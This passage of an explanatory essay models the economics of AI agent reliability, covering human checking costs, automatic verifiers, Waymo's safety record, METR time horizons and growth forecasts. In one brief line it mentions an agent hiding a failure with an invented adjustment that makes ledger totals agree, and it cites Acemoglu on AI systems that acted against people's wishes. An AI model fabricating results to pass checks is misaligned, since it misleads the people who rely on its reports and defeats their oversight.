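This comes to $45 per task at 80% success, $26 at 99%, and $25 at 100%. As long as a person still checks everything, improving an agent beyond 99% saves at most $1 per task.

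They become valuable again when the company can drop the check. If an undetected error costs $5,000, unchecked work costs:

*5 + (1 − p) × 5,000*

Dropping the check saves $20 but raises the cost of each error from $100 to $5,000. It saves money overall only if the error rate is below 20 ÷ 4,900, which means a success rate above about 99.6%. Unchecked work costs $55 at a 99% success rate, more than twice as much as checked work, but only $10 at 99.9%, well under half as much. Most of the benefit of better models therefore comes within a narrow range of reliability, and a company may see little change for years before models reach that range.

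The range depends on what an error costs and how expensive the check is:

| Cost of an undetected error | Success rate needed to drop a $20 check | Success rate needed to drop a $2 check |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | 95% | 99.5% |
| $5,000 | 99.6% | 99.96% |
| $50,000 | 99.96% | 99.996% |

When a check is cheaper, the AI needs a higher success rate before dropping the check makes sense, but dropping it also matters less. With a $2 check and a 99% success rate, a task costs $8, which already saves the company 92% compared with doing it by hand.

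These figures hold only if the check catches every error. If it misses one error in ten, the average cost at 80% success rises from $45 to $143, which is more than doing the task by hand. The agent then has to succeed at least 87% of the time to save money. Hidden failures, such as an invented adjustment that makes the totals agree, are therefore much more expensive than obvious ones.

As AI makes fewer false statements and fails fewer tasks, less work has to be redone, and eventually less has to be checked. Cheaper computing reduces only the $5 part of the bill.

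People can reduce their checking much sooner if an agent is better at judging when it might be wrong. With a 90% success rate, a task costs $35 if a person checks every result. If the agent flags a fifth of its results as doubtful, and these include all its errors, the person checks only those and the cost falls to $19. But if even one task in 1,000 contains an error that the agent doesn't flag, the cost rises to about $24.

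With longer horizons, one check can cover more work. Suppose an agent does ten linked tasks, a person checks only the final result for $20, and any error means redoing all ten by hand. If the agent succeeds on 99% of tasks, this costs about $17 per task, compared with $26 when each task is checked separately. At 95%, it costs $47, compared with $30. A single final check is cheaper only if the success rate per task is above about 98%.

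### When a program does the checking

A program that checks the work for almost nothing removes the $20 checking cost and makes retrying cheap. The table shows the average cost per task for an agent that succeeds half the time, if a person does any task that still fails after retries. One column assumes attempts are independent, and the other uses GPT-5's pattern of success and failure.

| Method | Independent attempts | GPT-5's pattern |
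|---|---|---|
| One attempt, $20 check by a person | $75 | $75 |
| Up to five attempts, $20 check each time | $52 | $101 |
| One attempt, free automatic check | $55 | $55 |
| Up to five attempts, free automatic check | $13 | $48 |

With GPT-5's pattern of successes and failures, paying a person to check up to five attempts costs slightly more than doing the work by hand, because the company pays for five checks on every task the agent can't do. If checking were free, retrying would still save a little money.

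Few automatic checks are as good as the perfect one in this example. A proof checker comes closest because it verifies every step of a proof, though a person still has to check that the proof is of the right statement. *Large Language Monkeys* contrasts proof checkers with software tests, which check a program's results on only some inputs. A program can pass all its tests and still fail on an input nobody tried. Similarly, a ledger can balance even when a payment is matched to the wrong invoice.

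Someone also has to build the check and find its faults. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) describes automatic tests for rebuilding old software with coding agents. Its developers found 28 faults in the tests, of which 24 caused them to reject correct work and two caused them to accept incorrect work. In all but one case, the developers had at first blamed the model. False rejections waste attempts, but false passes matter more because they limit how much retries can improve reliability, however many are made.

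Another AI model can check work that no simple program can, but more checking isn't always better. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) used a model to check a coding agent's individual steps. When the checker reviewed only 0.47% of the steps, the agent solved 72.3% of its tasks and cost 2% more to run than it did without the checker. When the checker reviewed every step, the agent solved 67.2% at a much higher cost. Training had mainly taught the checker when to step in, rather than how to choose the best alternative every time.

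### Whether costs grow faster than tasks

Agents cost more to run on longer tasks. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), Ord compared agents by their "hourly" cost, which is the cost of a task at the agent's 50% horizon divided by the hours a person would need to do it. He used a METR chart of how each agent's horizon grew with its budget.

At their cheapest, agents cost from 40 cents an hour for Grok 4 to $40 for o3, compared with about $120 for a software engineer. They became much more expensive near the limit of their ability. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, while o3 cost $350 an hour on 90-minute tasks. Ord saw moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially, which would make METR's trend a poor guide to what companies can afford. He also warned that the chart used an older model's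 prices for OpenAI's agents, so their true costs could be several times lower.

Another problem with the chart is that it shows the most an agent may spend on any task, not what it typically spends. An agent needs a few successes on very long tasks to reach a two-hour horizon, so the limit has to be high enough to cover those too. Costs calculated from token counts in METR's individual runs, at public prices, are much lower. GPT-5's median successful run on tasks of one to two hours cost about $1.29. On tasks near their 50% horizons, leading models' successful runs cost roughly 3% of a person's pay for the same work, and that share has not risen across generations. Even with spending capped at 1/32 of the human cost, the 50% horizon doubled about every three months. These figures may understate agents' costs, since the tasks they complete could be the cheaper ones, but they are better evidence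 than the chart.

The number of failed attempts is a separate reason why costs might rise. If an agent has a constant hazard rate, its chance of success halves each time the task grows by one 50% horizon, so the expected number of attempts doubles. With c as the agent's cost per hour of human work, t as the task's length and h as the 50% horizon:

*cost per success = c × t × 2^(t/h)*

A person's cost grows only in proportion to t. Beyond some length, then, the person is always cheaper, however little each run costs.

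How soon this happens depends on whether the hazard is constant. If it falls during a task, as Ord now thinks likely, success rates on very long tasks are higher and the cost grows much more slowly. The table uses a 50% horizon of twelve hours and a cost per run of 3% of the human cost. The last two columns show the longest task that an agent can do more cheaply than a person, one with a free automatic check and the other with a person who spends a fifth of the task's length checking each attempt.

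| Curve | Attempts per success, 40-hour task | Attempts per success, 160-hour task | Limit with a free check | Limit with a person checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 10 | about 10,000 | 61 hours | 25 hours |
| Weibull, shape 0.6 | 4 | 27 | 179 hours | 42 hours |
| Log-logistic, slope 0.6 | 3 | 6 | about 3,900 hours | 90 hours |

The choice of curve matters a lot when checking is free and much less when a person checks, because the person's time makes up most of the cost. Halving the cost of a run would add 12 hours to the 61-hour limit, but only about one hour to the 25-hour limit. Doubling the agent's horizon would double every limit in the table. At METR's latest rate, the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, so the exponential cost delays the automation of a task of any given length but doesn't prevent it.

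These limits are based on the assumption that each attempt succeeds or fails independently of the others. GPT-5's results suggest otherwise, so a sensible company would give up after a few failures instead of paying for 27 attempts. It could also split a long task into shorter ones and check each piece, although some projects are hard to split.

### The march of nines in driverless cars

The driverless car industry has spent longer than any other AI industry trying to get from mostly reliable to almost perfectly reliable. Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, discussed that history with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. A truck from Carnegie Mellon University was already driving itself in 1986. Around 2014, a friend at Waymo took Karpathy on a faultless drive around Palo Alto, and Karpathy thought the technology was very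 close.

Karpathy now calls the work a "march of nines" and, like Rabanser and colleagues, thinks each nine takes about as much work as the one before. He guessed that Tesla gained two or three nines in his five years there, or one every 20 to 30 months. At that pace, going from 90% to the three to five nines that Rabanser and colleagues want for high-stakes work would take three to ten years. The survey by Mertens and colleagues implies a much slower rate of one nine every seven to nine years. Neither rate is a forecast, and Karpathy's is only a recollection, but at either one, steady progress can take most of a decade or more.

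Waymo began as a Google project in 2009 and opened its driverless service to the public in 2020. Over more than 270 million miles, Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers on similar roads, which is the 82% reduction mentioned earlier. Crashes with serious injuries were down by 95%. Its cars drive about ten miles per ride (Waymo, 2026), so there is roughly one injury crash in 150,000 rides, or more than five nines of reliability. Human drivers would have about one in 27,000, so the standard Waymo had to beat was already above four nines.

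Researchers outside the company found similar results. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a study by an American road-safety institute, covered about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, and 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes two limits of the study. The cars weren't yet driverless on freeways, and they often travel empty, which leaves fewer people to injure.

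*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that California barred Waymo from freeways on 11 November 2026. Three of its cars had entered a closed construction zone on 5 November, and in a separate incident another had tried to get around police cars that were holding back traffic. Nobody was hurt, but Waymo paused driverless freeway rides in every city. It had also paused them in May after similar incidents. It made corrections and resumed the rides in late July, but its cars still drove into construction zones. Service on ordinary streets continued, with more than half a million rides a week.

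No one could have predicted this from an average crash rate. Waymo's cars share the same software, so when one makes a mistake in an unusual situation, others are likely to repeat it. Regulators reacted to the repeated mistakes even though the average crash rate was excellent. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that the cars would have to be "magnitudes safer" than human drivers for the service to expand.

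Waymo hasn't removed people entirely, either. In February 2026, it had about 70 remote assistants on duty for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Karpathy suspects that driverless services rely on hidden helpers more than passengers realise. Still, one assistant can cover dozens of cars because assistants deal with cars that run into problems instead of watching every mile. Automation saves much less when a clerk has to review every invoice.

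### Where office work differs

A self-driving car has to act within a fraction of a second, and nobody can undo a crash. An invoice agent can try again, ask a question, or wait for a clerk to review a payment. Offices can use these retries and checks to make the work more reliable, so an agent can be useful even if it is far less reliable than a car needs to be.

Patel suggested other reasons office automation might go faster. Driving teams spent years teaching cars to recognise their surroundings and respond sensibly to unfamiliar situations, while language models start with a lot of general knowledge. Running another copy of a model is also much cheaper than building another car. Karpathy agreed about the cost but doubted that general knowledge would save as much work as Patel hoped, because language models still have many gaps.

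In other ways, office work is harder to automate than driving. Offices contain thousands of different jobs, each with its own rare cases. Agents also work so fast that a low error rate can still produce frequent errors. Patel said humans make a driving mistake about once every seven years, and a coding agent could do the equivalent amount of work in much less time. Karpathy added that the damage from faulty software has almost no upper limit, since one security hole can expose the records of millions of people.

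Office errors are also harder to count than crashes. Crashes are usually noticed, and police records show how often human drivers have them. A wrong payment can go unnoticed for months, and few companies know how often their own clerks make one. To be 95% confident that an agent exceeds the 99.6% success rate needed to justify skipping a $20 review of each task, a company would have to review about 750 tasks and find no errors, at a cost of $15,000. Even an agent with a true success rate of 99.9% would have only about an even chance of passing. A large accounts department would soon recover that money, but a small firm might never recover it, especially if it had to repeat the test after every change of model.

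## How much reliability automation needs and what follows for growth

In most office work, an agent can take over once it makes about as few serious mistakes as the person now doing the job. The much stricter standard of three to five nines (99.9% to 99.999% reliability) applies to a smaller part of the economy. But even after agents have taken over most steps, the few they can't do reliably can still hold back growth.

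### Human parity or a fixed number of nines

*Human parity* means failing no more often than a competent person does at the same task. Suppose a clerk gets 1% of payments wrong and nobody checks them. A company that replaces the clerk with an unchecked agent breaks even when:

*agent's error rate = clerk's error rate + (clerk's cost − agent's cost) ÷ cost of an error*

If the clerk costs $100 per task and the agent $5, the agent can get 20% of payments wrong and still break even with the clerk when an error costs $500. That limit falls to 2.9% when an error costs $5,000 and 1.2% when it costs $50,000. As errors get more expensive, the limit approaches the clerk's own error rate but never falls below it. Checking the agent's work may still be cheaper than leaving it unchecked, but that is a separate decision from whether to replace the clerk.

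So a standard above human parity needs another justification. One is that copies of a model make the same mistakes, as Waymo's cars do. If a popular model misreads a new tax rule, thousands of companies' books could be wrong in the same week.

An agent may need to be more reliable than a single person if it replaces a whole system. People fail at trivial tasks about once in 100 to 200 attempts, according to research that METR used, so organisations usually achieve 99.9% reliability by having people check each other. An airliner has two pilots and backup instruments, and an agent that replaced all of them would have to match their combined failure rate. Regulators can also demand more than parity with humans, as California did when it barred Waymo from freeways.

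Rabanser and colleagues want three to five nines of reliability (99.9% to 99.999%) only for high-stakes work that an agent does alone. They point out that consistency is a fault in some creative work, where a writing assistant shouldn't produce the same story every time. They suggest that companies require unattended agents to meet a reliability threshold before moving them from testing to real use, much as regulators certify aircraft.

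| Kind of work | Examples | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviews the output | Drafts, code suggestions | Good enough to be worth reviewing |
| Nobody reviews it, but errors are cheap and easy to undo | Sorting email, labelling expenses | Can be well below human parity |
| Nobody reviews it, errors are costly, and people do it now | Paying invoices, driving | Human parity, or more if regulators insist |
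| One failure can hurt many people or spread through a system | Running an industrial plant, flying an airliner | Three to five nines, or more |

Most office jobs probably belong in the first three rows, but many include an occasional task from the fourth, such as changing the bank details for every supplier at once.

### Measuring agents against people

METR reports horizons at fixed success rates, but it also recorded how often its human testers succeeded. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* uses those records to find the longest task on which a model is more reliable than the testers. It describes both with METR's logistic curve, in the form:

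*log-odds of success = a + b × log₂(task length in minutes)*

Here a is the level of the curve and b, a negative number, is how much the log-odds change each time the task doubles in length. The testers have an a of 2.55 and a b of −0.39, while GPT-5 has 4.1 and −0.58. GPT-5 therefore starts out more reliable but gets worse faster as tasks get longer. The two curves cross at:

*length = 2^((a for people − a for the model) ÷ (b for the model − b for people))*

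With unrounded inputs, this gives 269 minutes, so GPT-5 beat the testers on tasks of up to about four and a half hours. But at that length, both have only about a 36% success rate on the curves, so matching these testers is a low bar for an employer.

This human-relative horizon doubled every 1.9 months across successive generations of models, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period. At those rates, models would match the testers on month-long tasks in December 2026 but wouldn't reach a one-month 50% horizon until November 2030. The human-relative horizon grows faster because the models' slopes have been approaching the testers' slope. As the difference between the slopes shrinks towards zero, the task length at which the curves cross grows without limit.

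Claude Opus 4.5 almost reached that point. Its slope was −0.40 and the testers' was −0.38, which put its human-relative horizon at 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released around the same time, had a horizon of 440 minutes by the same measure. According to the post, the larger number should not be taken literally, because it depends heavily on how often humans are assumed to finish long tasks. The testers' fitted success rate at 16 hours was only 22%, and METR thinks they had too little incentive to finish long tasks. If motivated professionals would succeed at 50% of 16-hour tasks, Opus 4.5's horizon falls to 36 minutes, slightly below GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 39.

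A flat curve also affects the two measures differently. Opus 4.5's curve was flatter than those of earlier models partly because it did slightly worse on short tasks. That lowers its 80% and 99% horizons but makes the model look superhuman on very long tasks. In the comments on *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, a reader objected that the models' slopes showed no consistent trend before Opus 4.5. The post's author replied that the trend was noisy but statistically significant for OpenAI's models, and agreed that matching METR's testers doesn't mean matching properly motivated engineers. The 1.9-month doubling time is therefore a poor basis for a forecast.

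The human baseline has less effect on the projected date when models overtake people at every task length. The post projected September 2026 using the testers' measured success rates, the end of December 2026 if people succeed at half of 16-hour tasks, and April 2027 if they succeed at 80% of them. METR's November update found that leading agents could finish tasks of about a working week, which allows a rough check. If agents succeed at half of these tasks, their success rate is well above the 14% that the testers' curve predicts for people on a 40-hour task. It is also above the 42% implied by the middle assumption, but below the 77% implied by the strongest one. The new tasks may differ in difficulty from the old ones, and nobody has published how often motivated professionals succeed at them.

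### Acemoglu's calculation and where reliability enters it

Acemoglu's 2024 paper *The simple macroeconomics of AI* bases its growth forecast on a version of Hulten's theorem. The theorem implies that the gain in *total factor productivity*, or how much the economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital, is roughly the share of tasks affected times the average cost saving on them.

MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* lists his inputs. AI can affect tasks worth 20% of GDP, companies can profitably automate 23% of those within ten years, and the average saving is 27% of labour costs, which make up 53.5% of the value of the work:

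*0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 ≈ 0.66% over ten years*

Acemoglu thinks even this may be too high, because the early studies that measured savings looked at easy-to-learn tasks, while many of the remaining tasks depend on context and have no objective measure of success. These hard-to-learn tasks are largely the ones developers find hard to score in training.

Reliability affects the first three inputs. It affects the 23% most directly, because the cost of errors and checks often determines whether automation pays. The 27% rises when a person can check less of the work. The 20% depends mainly on what AI can do at all, but a task that agents complete only occasionally hardly counts as one they can do. The last three rows of the table illustrate what happens as agents become more reliable and are not forecasts.

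| Case | Affected tasks, share of GDP | Profitable share of those | Cost saving | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 20% | 23% | 27% | 0.66% |
| Aghion and Bunel | 60% | 50% | 40% | 6.8% |
| Illustration: cheap checks make most affected tasks pay | 20% | 80% | 27% | 2.3% |
| The same, with agents able to do more kinds of work | 50% | 80% | 27% | 5.8% |
| The same, with most of the checking dropped | 50% | 80% | 60% | 12.8% |

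The illustrations keep Acemoglu's labour share, while the economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used 57%. Even if every affected task became profitable, Acemoglu's forecast would rise only to 2.9%. For larger gains, agents would have to do more kinds of work or save more on each task. Because the inputs multiply, increasing the profitable share of tasks, the range of work and the savings per task together raises the result almost twentyfold.

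Forecasts based on the same approach therefore vary widely. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes three scenarios for AI up to 2030. According to the MIT Stone Center, their productivity gains over six years are 0.7%, 3.1% and 13.4%. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) also starts from Acemoglu's framework, but assumes that AI affects more occupations and bases its adoption timeline on the spread of the commercial web and cloud computing.

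The version of Acemoglu's paper published in 2025 kept the 0.66% figure, and in May 2026 he said his view had changed little in two years, according to Digital Today. A month later he put the gain at about 0.55% over a decade, with about 5% of tasks profitably automated in the near term and GDP 1% to 1.5% higher (Lichtenberg 2026, *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse*). He thinks very large gains from automation would require something close to artificial general intelligence, which he doubts is near.

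Acemoglu's recent objections are largely about reliability. In a debate reprinted in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans 2026), he grants that current models have impressive capabilities but suspects that training has made them "a brittle house of cards" that will malfunction more as people ask more of them. He was writing about AI systems that had acted against people's wishes, not about bookkeeping errors. The economist Joshua Gans replied that a system can be both highly intelligent and distorted, and that people may learn to manage its distortions as they manage other people's.

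So far the economic data look more like Acemoglu's forecast than the larger ones. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, find that AI's effect on productivity growth appears small and that the recent pickup probably has older causes. But they also find that most firms use AI lightly or not at all, so the data are weak evidence of what dependable agents would do. One of Acemoglu's inputs may already be too low. In his calculation, companies profitably automate 4.6% of the economy's tasks after ten years, while Todd's review of forecasts found that people were already doing 5.7% of work tasks with AI help by the end of 2025. Help isn't the same as profitable automation, but the comparison suggests the affected share can grow quickly.

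### When one weak step spoils the product

Acemoglu's formula adds up the savings from separate tasks, but in many jobs the tasks depend on one another. The economist Michael Kremer modelled this dependence in 1993 and named his model after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. According to *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022), if any step in the model fails, the whole production process fails. In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, the economist Alex Imas gives everyday examples, such as a cook who follows most of a recipe or a drummer who is mostly on the beat.

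A high average score can do little for a company if the agent is unreliable at one step of a job. Suppose a job has ten steps, and an agent does nine with 99.9% reliability and one with 80%. The whole job succeeds about 79% of the time. Making the nine good steps perfect would raise that only to 80%, while halving the failures in the weak step would raise it to 89%.

Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, add the worker's time to this kind of model. They assume that when a machine takes over some steps, the worker spends the freed time on the others and does them better. For example, an accountant might do four steps, each with 90% reliability, so that the whole job succeeds 66% of the time. An agent then takes over two of them, and the accountant, with twice as long for the other two, makes half as many mistakes in each. The job would now succeed slightly more often than before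 even if the agent got each of its steps right only 86% of the time. In this case, an agent can be useful even though it is less reliable than the accountant was and nobody checks its work.

Because each step affects the value of the others, companies may need to automate several at once or none. Adoption can then come in jumps even when AI improves smoothly, as in the model of Demirer and colleagues. Gans and Goldfarb also find that workers' income can rise under partial automation because their remaining steps become more valuable. They conclude that indexes that add up each job's exposure to AI, task by task, overstate how many workers AI will displace.

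### Weak links in the whole economy

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply the same idea to economic growth. Their model depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, σ, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If σ is below 1, every task is essential, and unlimited amounts of some can't replace the rest. They use 0.3. If machines do tasks that account for a share s of the economy's costs with infinite productivity, and nothing else changes, output is multiplied by:

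*(1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))*

Software is about 2% of US GDP, so automating all of it perfectly would raise GDP by less than 1%. If cognitive work is a third of GDP, automating all of it would raise GDP by only about 18%.

These gains are small partly because the calculation assumes that no people or equipment move from automated tasks to the remaining ones. If they all moved and were as productive as those already doing the remaining tasks, the exponent would become 1 ÷ (1 − σ). That is an upper limit, because a bookkeeper, for example, can't quickly become an electrician. The table extends the original formula to show both extremes.

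| Share of the economy automated perfectly | Output if nobody moves | Output if everyone moves |
|---|---|---|
| One third | 1.2 times | 1.8 times |
| Half | 1.3 times | 2.7 times |
| 80% | 2.0 times | 10 times |
| 90% | 2.7 times | 27 times |
| 95% | 3.6 times | 72 times |
| 99% | 7.2 times | 720 times |

If no workers move to the remaining tasks, automating 90% of the economy less than triples output, and the next nine percentage points add more than the first 90 did. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, likewise argues that growth accelerates only after automation removes the vast majority of weak links. But if workers can move, even partial automation can raise output a great deal. How far they can move depends on the remaining work. Freed clerks might well take over telephone calls to suppliers, but they can help check an agent's tax advice only if they know enough tax law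 to spot its errors.

Workers also need time to move between occupations. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and GDP grows by 15% a year, but nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Their labour would ease the bottlenecks, but they are still looking for work in other occupations.

Growth could be fast for a long time even if some tasks are never automated. Jones and Tonetti consider a case in which people always do 5% of tasks, such as rewiring a renovated building or comforting a patient with dementia. Growth eventually slows to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5% a year. Before then, output would rise 3.6-fold even if no workers switched tasks. Spread over 30 years, that would be growth of about 4.4% a year.

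In their simulations, the pace of automation matters much more over the next few decades than whether the last tasks are ever automated. If machines keep improving at the rate they have across private business, growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. The growth paths are indistinguishable for about 75 years whether or not every task is eventually automated. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040.

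Other forecasters disagree mainly about that pace. In *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor cites a version of the model whose fastest scenario reaches 13% growth by 2040, but predicts that earlier automation will bring at least 30%. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, accept that AI capabilities are improving extremely fast but consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They think 4% to 5% is a more reasonable baseline, still far above Acemoglu's forecast.

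The pace also depends on the standard each task has to meet. If people are 99% reliable at a task, agents that match them still need three more nines to reach an absolute standard of five nines (99.999%). Gaining those three would take about five years at the fastest rate Karpathy recalled from Tesla, and up to 27 years at the slowest rate implied by the survey by Mertens and colleagues. Tasks that need five nines could therefore remain weak links long after agents have matched people at them, unless people keep checking that work or move into it from jobs agents have taken over.
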